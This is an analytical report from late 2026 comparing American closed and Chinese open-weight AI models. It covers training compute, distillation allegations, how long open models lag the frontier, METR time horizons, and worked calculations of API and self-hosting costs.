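On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This seems to make computing power less important. The operation counts include reinforcement learning as well as initial training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

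A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 H100 chips 100 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that, so the run would need 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 2.9 million chip-days. Those 29,000 chips are 3% of the capacity that Chinese firms were expected to be able to rent abroad at the end of 2026, so a well-funded Chinese company could probably find enough for one such run.

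A lab would also have to know how to train the model. Kaplan published the amount of computing but not the methods, and finding good methods takes many experiments. Epoch AI found that AI labs spend most of their computing on experiments, and that even MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on them than on final training runs. Even so, Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

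The word "most" also allows for exceptions. A commenter under backslashN's post points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have needed more than 10^26 operations without contradicting the statement. If efficient methods spread quickly, all the leading labs should be about equally efficient. But Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish believes his company trains more efficiently than its rivals, although he cannot see their figures, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

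Past breakthroughs have nevertheless spread within months, as when DeepSeek-R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that R1 needed 4 × 10^24 operations, perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI had used, though the OpenAI figure is speculative. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis think the process is speeding up. They divide the history of language models into three eras and calculate that the time open models took to match each era's first leading closed model halved from one era to the next. In the reasoning era, which began in September 2024, it took 8.5 months. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. However, three eras allow only two such comparisons, and closed labs have released better models by the time an open model catches the first one of an era.

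Epoch AI doubts that copying can offset a tenfold disadvantage. Even a lab that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run. US labs can copy too, and open models are the easiest to learn from. If both sides become twice as efficient, the disadvantage is still tenfold.

Some methods bring larger gains to labs with more computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design saves 10% on a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A lab with only enough computing power for smaller runs would gain less from copying such a method.

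### Distillation

Chinese developers may also save computing power by distilling American models. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many requests, then trains its own model to produce similar ones. Labs routinely distill their own models, for example to make smaller versions. The dispute is about developers who distill a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending Claude more than 16 million prompts to improve their own models (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times). In June it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, then alleged that Moonshot had used outputs from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3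 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the American allegations groundless. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports that Beijing has also accused US companies of training on Chinese models. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang's article appeared.

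*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes how American developers build products on Chinese open models. But Moonshot's licence allows others to build on its weights, so this differs from what Anthropic alleges.

Anthropic and OpenAI can see the traffic on their own services, but they compete with the companies they accuse and would benefit from limits on those companies. There is little independent evidence. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites some researchers who saw no proof and pointed to K3's own technical innovations. The dates also limit what Kratsios's allegation can explain, because Fable 5 was 37 days old when K3 launched and its outputs could have affected only the last stages of K3's training. Older Claude models could have contributed earlier.

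K3's test results are compatible with distillation, meaning that it was trained on Claude's answers, but they do little to prove it. The Decoder sees indirect support in the fact that K3 did well on general tests but badly at building cyberattacks. A model trained on Claude's answers would have this weakness, because Anthropic's safety filters block answers about advanced attacks. But K3 was also far behind on research mathematics, which no safety filter blocks. A few weeks later, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had more than doubled its predecessor's score on the same cyberattack test, so a Chinese lab can improve at this skill even though American services block it.

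DeepSeek tested distillation by training several small Qwen models on outputs from R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on the mathematics test MATH, compared with R1's 97%, but only 34% on the science questions of GPQA, compared with R1's 72%. Distillation can therefore pass on a narrow skill cheaply while losing much of the broader knowledge. It also needs only a modest amount of data. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

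Based on this and similar cases, Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows the tenfold gap in computing by "several times" but does not close it. Nathan Lambert, writing for Interconnects, thinks distillation matters less, and argues that changes in access to American models' outputs will not determine the balance between open and closed models. Both say that learning to reason and act well also requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error instead of imitation.

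A simple model shows how much of the lag is at stake. Let R be the leader's computing divided by the follower's. Let G be the factor by which effective computing grows each year, counting both more chips and better methods. If both sides grow equally fast, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

log R / log G years

The table assumes that R starts at 10, that G is 10, and that distillation cuts the computing a follower needs to a third.

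| Case | Effective disadvantage (R) | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| With distillation | 3.3 | 6 |
| With distillation, after losing 30% of computing | 4.8 | 8 |
| Without distillation | 10 | 12 |
| Without distillation, after losing 30% of computing | 14.3 | 14 |

The first row is close to the measured lags for general ability. The lags in months depend on the assumed growth, G, but the proportional changes do not. Losing a threefold saving would make the lag 1.9 times as long, and losing the 30% of computing that Chinese firms rent abroad would add about 30% to the lag in the first row. If Lambert is right and distillation saves only a third of the computing, losing it would lengthen the lag by about a fifth. The model leaves out differences in talent and data, and treats the loss of computing as a single event. If Chinese computing keeps growing more slowly than American computing, the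 lag will increase every year.

Tighter restrictions on access to Nvidia chips and efforts to limit distillation may come at the same time. They could widen the gap through 2027, according to a CNBC report cited in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026).

### Advantages that leading labs keep to themselves

AI systems now help to build their successors, which could let the leaders pull away even if nothing changes in chips or distillation. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, studied internal data from Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Outsiders cannot fully check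 this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that Anthropic knows useful things its rivals have not yet worked out. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a METR employee describes gains in computing efficiency as a very large part of the acceleration.

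Suppose an open developer is four months behind and keeps its old pace while the frontier moves twice as fast. After a year, measured at the old rate, the open developer has made 12 months of progress and the frontier has made 24. The look-back lag has grown from four months to eight. Chinese labs also use AI in their research, so their pace would probably rise too, but they have weaker models and fewer chips to run them on.

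The leading labs also use models they do not sell. Kaplan's charts include three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the best one on sale, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI has published results for an unreleased November model. These models can help with research before any competitor can test or imitate them.

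Counting from release dates understates the distance between the labs. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and they estimate that Fable was released 114 days after Mythos finished training. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after Fable 5.1, the first closed model of its level. If Fable 5.1 had also waited 114 days after training, the distance would be 178 days, or almost six months. The true figure is probably lower, because Moonshot also needs time between training and release.

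Paying customers give closed labs another advantage. Lambert argues that when people use Claude Code or Codex for their daily work, they show Anthropic and OpenAI which tasks matter and where the models fail, and that the companies can use this for reinforcement learning. He calls it the first clear technical area in which closed labs can dominate. A company that downloads a Chinese model and runs it privately, as Airbnb does, sends no data or money to the developer.

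American AI companies use their revenue to buy more computing power. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated in May that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

### Whether the best Chinese models will stay open

A developer could also widen the open-weight lag by no longer publishing its best weights, even if Chinese research keeps pace. Free downloads don't directly earn back the cost of training. Lambert predicted in mid-2026 that Chinese open-weight labs would be the first to have trouble raising funds, possibly before the end of the year, with effects on their models three to nine months later. One sign of pressure came on 16 August, when DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their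 previous level. Mozilla calls this the first list-price increase for an open model.

AI companies have switched between open and closed releases in both directions. Alibaba, which had already kept Qwen3-Max closed, showed signs in early 2026 of moving further toward closed models, according to Epoch AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in July 2024, but Meta later planned a closed flagship model. Baidu became more open after DeepSeek-R1's success, releasing ERNIE 4.5 with open weights. A developer's past releases are therefore weak evidence of whether it will release the weights of a model that customers would pay a high price for.

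The Chinese government has so far encouraged openness. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) quotes President Xi Jinping's call that year to "encourage open-source development". Chinese policy documents link openness to a larger developer community, common standards and less dependence on foreign technology. Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese developers copied language-model projects for further work much more often around major US policy events, while the rate among American developers hardly changed. The timing fits the idea that US restrictions make open models more attractive in China, but it doesn't prove that they do.

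That support might weaken if Beijing saw a model's abilities as a military asset or a security risk. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and a government could demand a longer delay or block a release permanently. Proposed US restrictions could also affect who may use new releases.

If Chinese labs stopped releasing open weights, users would keep the weights they have, but those would fall behind quickly. An open model that starts four months behind the US frontier and has no successor is 16 months behind a year later. Other open developers could take over, but the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months further behind the frontier than Kimi K3 at release.

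### What a lag means in task length

METR's time horizons can be used to convert a lag in months into a difference in task length. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

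If the time horizon doubles every d months, a model that is L months behind can handle tasks shorter by a factor of

2^(L/d)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a four-month lag gives a ratio of 2^(4/3.6), or about 2.2, and an eight-month lag gives 4.7. Mozilla made a similar calculation from older METR data, using a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, and got a ratio of 1.74.

| Lag in months | Ratio if horizons double every 5.5 months | Ratio if they double every 3.6 months | Horizon when the frontier is at 27 hours (3.6-month doubling) |
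|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 18 hours |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 4.4 (Mozilla's fit) | 1.74 | 2.3 | 11.6 hours |
| 8 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 5.8 hours |

Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months thus corresponds to a ratio of 2.3 at the newer pace. For the same reason, the lag can shrink while the gap stays the same. If the lag halves from eight months to four and the doubling time also halves, the ratio doesn't change.

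METR (2026) warned in January that its time-horizon estimates had historically been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, and by somewhat less when comparing two models. A ratio of 1.5 is therefore hard to distinguish from no gap, while a ratio of 4.7 probably reflects a real one. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that would take a person 12 hours, so the figure doesn't mean it can safely work alone for that long. The model also usually works much faster than the person would.

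Mozilla also estimated that open models' horizons double every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But if closed models' horizons now double every 3.6 months and open models' still take 3.9, the ratio of closed to open horizons would grow by about 19% a year. Shortening the closed models' doubling time by about two months is therefore enough to change the forecast from parity to a slowly widening gap. Neither projection is reliable, because Mozilla and METR used different sets of tasks.

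### Signs that the gap is widening or closing

Several observations in 2027 would help to show which way the gap is moving.

| What to watch | Sign of a widening gap | Sign of a closing gap |
|---|---|---|
| Time until an open-weight model matches Claude Fable 5.2 on the Progress Index (368 points) | More than the five months that Fable 5 took | About two months, as with Fable 5.1 |
| Results on newly written private tests | Chinese models again lose much more of their score than the leading closed models | They keep a similar share of their score |
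| Training after the November chip rule | Moonshot and DeepSeek postpone larger models or only train existing ones further | They train larger new models on Chinese chips |
| Progress after US companies limit distillation | Chinese scores on general tests rise more slowly | They rise as fast as before |
| Time horizons measured on the same tasks | Closed models double faster | Open models double faster |
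| Time between a model's launch and the release of its weights | Months, or no release | The 11 or 12 days that Moonshot took in 2026 |

Another sign may be the share of AI research that AI itself performs. If that share rose at American labs but not in China, it would point to a wider gap before any public test could detect it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on this share and on how labs divide up their computing power.

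The first Chinese releases of 2027 will be a poor test of the chip rule, because their developers will have done much of the training before it took effect. Models that developers start training in 2027 will be a better test.

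## How to work out what a task costs

Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol has the same price and that Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much. The cost of a job also depends on how many tokens the model needs, what discount its developer gives on repeated text, and how often the model fails. These differ between models, so a job won't necessarily cost the same with Kimi as with Sol, or twice as much with Opus.

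The number of tokens alone can greatly change what a task costs. K3.1 Pro produced 150 million output tokens on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, while the median for comparable models was 87 million. At $10 per million, that is $1,500 instead of $870. Counting every kind of token, K3.1 Pro cost an average of $2.11 per task, making it the 85th cheapest of 113 models. Many of the cheaper models are also much weaker.

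### A formula for finished work

Most providers charge one price for new input, a lower price for cached input, and the highest price for output, which includes the model's reasoning. Cached input is text that the provider has recently processed and whose intermediate results it has kept. Caching matters most for agents, which resend the whole history of the job at each step. An agent that takes 40 steps with an average history of 50,000 tokens sends 2 million input tokens, nearly all of them repeats.

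One attempt at a task costs

N × P(new) + H × P(cached) + O × P(output)

where N, H and O are the amounts of new input, cached input and output in millions of tokens, and each P is the price per million. The cost per finished task is then

A × (cost of one attempt) / S

where A is the average number of attempts per task, retries included, and S is the share of tasks that end with a correct result. If a company gives a model 100 tasks, the model makes 130 attempts and 90 tasks end correctly, each finished task costs 1.3/0.9, or 1.44 times as much as one attempt.

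If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the retry limit would not affect this ratio. A model that succeeds half the time would need two attempts per finished task on average. In practice, a model that has failed a task once is more likely to fail it again, so retries usually help less than the formula suggests.

Billing rules for failed requests also differ. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* states that Google does not charge for requests that return an error. Since 13 November 2026, however, Google has charged for Gemini 4 answers longer than 32,000 tokens even if the request later times out.

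### Two jobs at the same prices

CAISI used these prices per million tokens when it compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini:

| | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

V4 Pro costs more than twice as much for new input but only a fifth as much for cached input, so which model is cheaper depends on the job. For example, a document job might use 200,000 tokens of new input, 800,000 of cached input and 20,000 of output, while a longer agent job might use 50,000 tokens of new input, 2 million of cached input and 30,000 of output.

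| Job and model | New input | Cached input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document job, V4 Pro | $0.348 | $0.012 | $0.070 | $0.43 |
| Document job, GPT-5.4 mini | $0.150 | $0.060 | $0.090 | $0.30 |
| Agent job, V4 Pro | $0.087 | $0.029 | $0.104 | $0.22 |
| Agent job, GPT-5.4 mini | $0.038 | $0.150 | $0.135 | $0.32 |

V4 Pro is 43% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini for the document job and 32% cheaper for the agent job. Many comparisons miss this because they blend the input and output list prices, counting three input tokens for every output token, and ignore the cache. That gives $2.18 per million tokens for V4 Pro and $1.69 for GPT-5.4 mini, so GPT-5.4 mini looks cheaper for everything.

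These totals are for one attempt. For the document job, V4 Pro would need a success rate 1.43 times as high as GPT-5.4 mini's to cost the same per finished task. If GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 60% of the time, V4 Pro would need to succeed 86% of the time.

Success rates matter even more when a person has to check the results. Suppose that V4 Pro completes 60% of agent jobs and GPT-5.4 mini 70%, with no retries. Tokens alone cost $0.37 per finished job with V4 Pro and $0.46 with GPT-5.4 mini. If a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends two minutes checking each attempt, that adds $2 per attempt and raises the cost per finished job to $3.70 with V4 Pro and $3.32 with GPT-5.4 mini. For work that needs human review, a buyer should look at success rates before token prices.

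### What CAISI and AISI measured

CAISI found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI left two of its nine benchmarks out of the comparison because its cost method could not yet handle partial scores on PortBench, and GPT-5.4 mini's run on ARC-AGI-2 had technical problems. It counted only tasks that both models solved, so its figures leave out the cost of failed attempts.

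The choice of GPT-5.4 mini is open to criticism. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The price rule removed the models that would have made V4 Pro look cheapest, so the comparison was unlikely to show a large saving. Because the rule used price per token, it may also have removed a model with expensive tokens that needs few of them.

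Still, GPT-5.4 mini is a sensible model for a buyer to compare with V4 Pro. The two had similar ability in CAISI's tests, and a company that can do the work with a cheap American model has no reason to use an expensive one for the comparison.

The prices are a bigger problem, because DeepSeek's customers were paying much less than CAISI assumed. The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75%* (2026) reports that DeepSeek announced the discount on 27 April, four days before CAISI published, as a promotion until 5 May. CAISI had good reason to ignore a short promotion and use the list price, but DeepSeek then made the cut permanent, according to Digital Pakistan. If every kind of token had cost a quarter of its list price, V4 Pro would have been 65% to 88% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on each of the seven benchmarks.

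That advantage lasted until August. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reports that DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Pro's output from $0.87 to $3.96 at peak hours and half that at other times. In September the company replaced V4 Pro on its own service with a smaller model. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) gives the date of the switch as 14 September. The cost of the two jobs for a customer who kept sending requests to "V4 Pro" changed as follows:

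| Price in force | Document job | Agent job |
|---|---|---|
| List price used by CAISI | $0.43 | $0.22 |
| After the 75% cut | $0.11 | $0.06 |
| From 16 August, peak | $0.38 | $0.27 |
| From 16 August, off-peak | $0.19 | $0.14 |
| From 14 September, peak (V4.1 Flash answers) | $0.09 | $0.06 |

The cost of the agent job rose about fivefold in August and fell by more than three quarters in September. Any claim about how much cheaper DeepSeek is therefore needs to include the date and, since August, the time of day.

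AISI found much larger savings than CAISI in its July tests of hacking ability. One run on its simulated company network, with 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. AISI also compared costs on individual tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Pair of models | Cost per task, closed model | Cost per task, open model | Ratio |
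|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 |

AISI used DeepSeek's discounted prices and compared the open models with some of the most expensive American models, while CAISI chose one of the cheapest. The kind of work also favoured DeepSeek. A run of a hundred million tokens cost $1.19, or about one cent per million, which is possible only if at least 98% of them were cached input. At August's peak prices, the same run would have cost roughly $7 to $8, still less than a tenth of the cost with Opus.

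However, the $1.19 is the price of a run, and V4 Pro got less far into the network than either version of Opus. The per-task figures also leave out tasks that either model failed to solve reliably. AISI calculated the costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models on other hosts, so it may have paid different amounts.

金融界's *DeepSeek公告：API服务将大幅涨价* (August 2026) cites a Reuters report that Claude Fable 5 cost over 100 times as much to run through Artificial Analysis' tests as a version of DeepSeek's flagship model. Ten days after that article appeared, DeepSeek more than quadrupled its peak prices, which would have cut the ratio to about 25 or less.

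### Prices in December 2026

The American prices in the table come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and its help page covering GPT-6 Luna, and Google Cloud. Moonshot AI publishes the price of Kimi K3. The DeepSeek prices come from an October listing by Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells access to AI models. The last two columns show what the document job and the agent job would cost with each model, assuming that every model uses the same number of tokens.

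| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Document job | Agent job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $2.72 | $2.40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $2.56 | $2.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $1.36 | $1.20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $1.36 | $1.20 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $1.14 | $1.20 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $0.76 | $0.80 |
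| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $0.76 | $0.80 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.68 | $0.60 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | $0.09 | $0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $0.04 | $0.03 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.04 | $0.04 |

K3.1 Pro's list prices for new input and output are a quarter of Claude Fable 5.2's, but it costs 40% as much on the agent job because both models have the same price for cached input. If K3.1 Pro used two and a half times as many tokens as Fable 5.2, the job would cost the same with either model. K3.1 Pro costs a third more than GPT-6.2 Sol on the agent job, although the two have the same list prices for new input and output.

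Moonshot's model is therefore cheap only compared with the most expensive American models. DeepSeek's is cheap, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs about the same. The table doesn't show which of these models would complete the work, and a company that can use Luna or V4.1 Flash probably has easier tasks than one that is considering Fable.

These prices have changed quickly. Until Google's half-price promotion ended on 30 November, Gemini 4 Argon cost the same as K3.1 Pro for new input and output, and half as much for cached input. The agent job would then have cost $0.60 with Argon. In September, Mozilla calculated that the best open model was two points behind Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index at 30% of its list price, and three points behind the closed leader at 60% of its list price. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla's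 technology chief has described Mozilla's report as partly advocacy.

Several surcharges and discounts can change a bill by more than the difference between two models:

- **Storing text in the cache.** OpenAI and Anthropic charge 25% more than the normal input price to store text for a short time, and more for longer storage. If all the new input in the document job went into the cache, the job would cost $0.40 more with GPT-6.2 Astra.
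- **Waiting.** Anthropic takes 50% off for work that can wait in a batch. OpenAI takes 30% off background requests on several models if the customer accepts a two-hour window, and 40% off for eight hours.
- **Time of day.** DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* sets peak hours at 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays. These are working hours in Beijing. They include much of the morning in western Europe, but the whole American working day is off-peak.
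- **Location.** Anthropic adds 10% for processing only in the United States, and OpenAI adds the same for regional processing on recent models.

### Why the Chinese models are cheap

The cost of processing a token depends mainly on the number of active parameters. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, but only 8 billion are active when processing input and 16 billion when generating output (DeepSeek, 2026). V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so V4.1 Flash needs about a sixth as much computing for each input token and a third as much for each output token.

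Long jobs also take up memory. As a language model processes text, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value (KV) cache and reuses them to generate each new token. A provider that can store these results in less space can serve more customers with the same chips and charge less for repeated text. According to DeepSeek, V4.1 Flash's cache needs a quarter as much fast memory and an eighth as much disk storage as the previous generation's. Moonshot has also reduced the memory needed for model weights. SemiAnalysis notes that the later stages of Kimi K3's training prepared it to run with weights of about four bits each.

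DeepSeek's price changes in September roughly match these savings. V4.1 Flash's peak output price is 30% of V4 Pro's August price, close to the one-third ratio in computing. For new input, the price ratio is 23% and the computing ratio is 16%. This supports the company's explanation that it was passing on lower costs. It doesn't show that Chinese models are more efficient than American ones, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the size of their models. Anthropic and DeepSeek now offer similar discounts for repeated text. Cached input costs 2.5% of the price of new input on Fable 5.2 and 2% on V4.1 Flash.

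Competition also pushes prices down, especially for open weights, since any host can offer the same model. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists eight companies other than DeepSeek that sell access to the model. None charges more than DeepSeek's peak price for input or output. For output, Fireworks AI charges 55% of that peak price, Luminal 45%, and DeepInfra, which was running a promotion, 35%.

American developers have cut their prices as well. *GPT-5.6 API pricing changes*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, lists cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra on 30 July, three days after Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights. The timing is only weak evidence that OpenAI was responding to Chinese competition. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* presents the cuts as part of a strategy of making each generation of models more efficient. Prices were also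 falling long before then. Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold each year.

Whether Chinese developers sell below cost is much less certain. DeepSeek's pricing in 2026 gives some grounds for suspicion. It made its 75% price cut permanent while, by its own account, it was short of advanced computing power, and it did not confirm whether new Huawei chips had made the cut possible. In August it raised prices to "allocate resources more reasonably", while it was raising money and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that had been losing money on each request might do this, but so might a profitable company with more customers than its chips could serve. The off-peak discount fits the latter explanation well.

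Third-party hosts' prices are the best available evidence against a large subsidy. These hosts buy or rent their own chips, and several charge less than DeepSeek for the same model. Unless they are all losing money too, the cost of running V4.1 Flash must be below DeepSeek's peak price. But some may be spending investors' money to win customers, and a host can save money by compressing the weights, which lowers quality. DeepSeek's accounts would be better evidence, and a public share offering would normally require the company to publish them.

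Running costs don't include research. The price of Claude or GPT has to help pay for experiments and training runs, on which American companies spend far more than Moonshot or DeepSeek. A host that downloads free weights pays for none of the developer's research. Lower research costs therefore probably explain part of the price difference, particularly if Chinese developers save computing by learning from American models. But no developer publishes how much of its price goes towards research, so any estimate of this effect is a guess.

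### The $5.6 million model

Many people still think Chinese models are priced low because they cost almost nothing to train. The idea comes from DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek claimed to have trained V3 for $5.6 million, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called a "joke of a budget". It also reports that American technology stocks lost $1 trillion in value at one point after the release of DeepSeek-R1.

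DeepSeek's technical report bases the figure on a final training run of about 2.79 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The report notes that this excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips, which DeepSeek owned. In September 2025, the company said the additional training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000, again counting only chip time and excluding the cost of V3 itself.

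These numbers are plausible estimates for a final training run, but they are not the full cost of developing the models, and they are now two model generations old. They also matter little for the price of a task, because a developer pays for training once, however many customers it serves, while the computing needed for each request depends on the model's size and design.

### Running the weights on rented servers

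A company that downloads the weights pays for hardware by the hour rather than by the token, so it saves money only above a certain volume of work.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits (half a byte) each. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the parameters takes at least ten of them. K3 has the same number of parameters, but its files total 1.56 terabytes and would need twelve chips. The model also needs room for its cache, and providers usually rent out these chips in servers of eight, so in practice the company needs two servers, with 16 chips and 2.26 terabytes of memory in total.

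The rent for an H200 varies with the provider and the length of the contract. The calculation here assumes $3 per chip-hour, and the result rises or falls in proportion. Sixteen chips then cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. The agent job costs $0.80 on Moonshot's own service, so the servers pay for themselves at

48 / 0.80 = 60 jobs an hour

or one a minute, day and night. At $2 per chip-hour the threshold is 40 jobs an hour, and at $5 it is 100.

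To complete 60 agent jobs an hour, the servers have to write an average of 500 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis measured 77 tokens per second for one user of K3.1 Pro, so that is like serving six or seven users at once, which two servers of this size should manage. It is harder for a company to find that much work at all hours. If its staff use the model only eight hours a day, 22 days a month, but the company rents the servers full time, it has to fit the same 43,800 monthly jobs into 176 hours. That is about 250 jobs an hour and more than 2,000 output tokens per second.

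Staff time adds to the cost. If maintaining the servers takes $10,000 of an engineer's time each month, the threshold rises from 43,800 to 56,300 jobs a month. In Mozilla's survey, 24% of developers named maintenance and updates as a challenge with open models, and 23% named complex deployment.

The cost of self-hosting should be compared with the price of the cheapest paid model that can do the work, which may not be the model the company wants to host. If V4.1 Flash could handle the same agent jobs for $0.06 each, the two Kimi servers would have to run more than 760 jobs an hour to match that price.

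### Smaller models and licence terms

Smaller models need less hardware. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, lists V4 Pro at 865 gigabytes, which fits on one server with eight H200s, and V4 Flash at 160 gigabytes. Yotta Labs says V4 Flash needs at least two H200s, and the newer V4.1 Flash needs at least a server with eight chips. The table uses the same $3 per chip-hour. It compares the cost of running V4 Flash with DeepSeek's price for V4.1 Flash, because DeepSeek no longer offers V4 Flash.

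| Model on own servers | Chips | Rent per hour | Price of an agent job on the paid service | Agent jobs per hour to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 16 | $48 | $0.80 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8 | $24 | $0.063 (peak) | 380 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2 | $6 | $0.063 (peak) | 95 |

The last two thresholds double at off-peak prices. To break even with V4.1 Flash at peak prices, the server would have to generate almost 3,200 tokens per second around the clock. A specialist host can get much closer to that because it combines requests from many customers and spreads the model over more machines. DeepSeek invites companies planning 2,000-chip deployments to contact it, which suggests the scale at which these models run most efficiently.

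Self-hosting a cheap model will therefore rarely save a single company money. It can still be worthwhile for control over data, or to keep a version that nobody can withdraw. DeepSeek gave its customers four days' notice before switching their V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash, while a company with its own copy of V4 Pro could keep using it.

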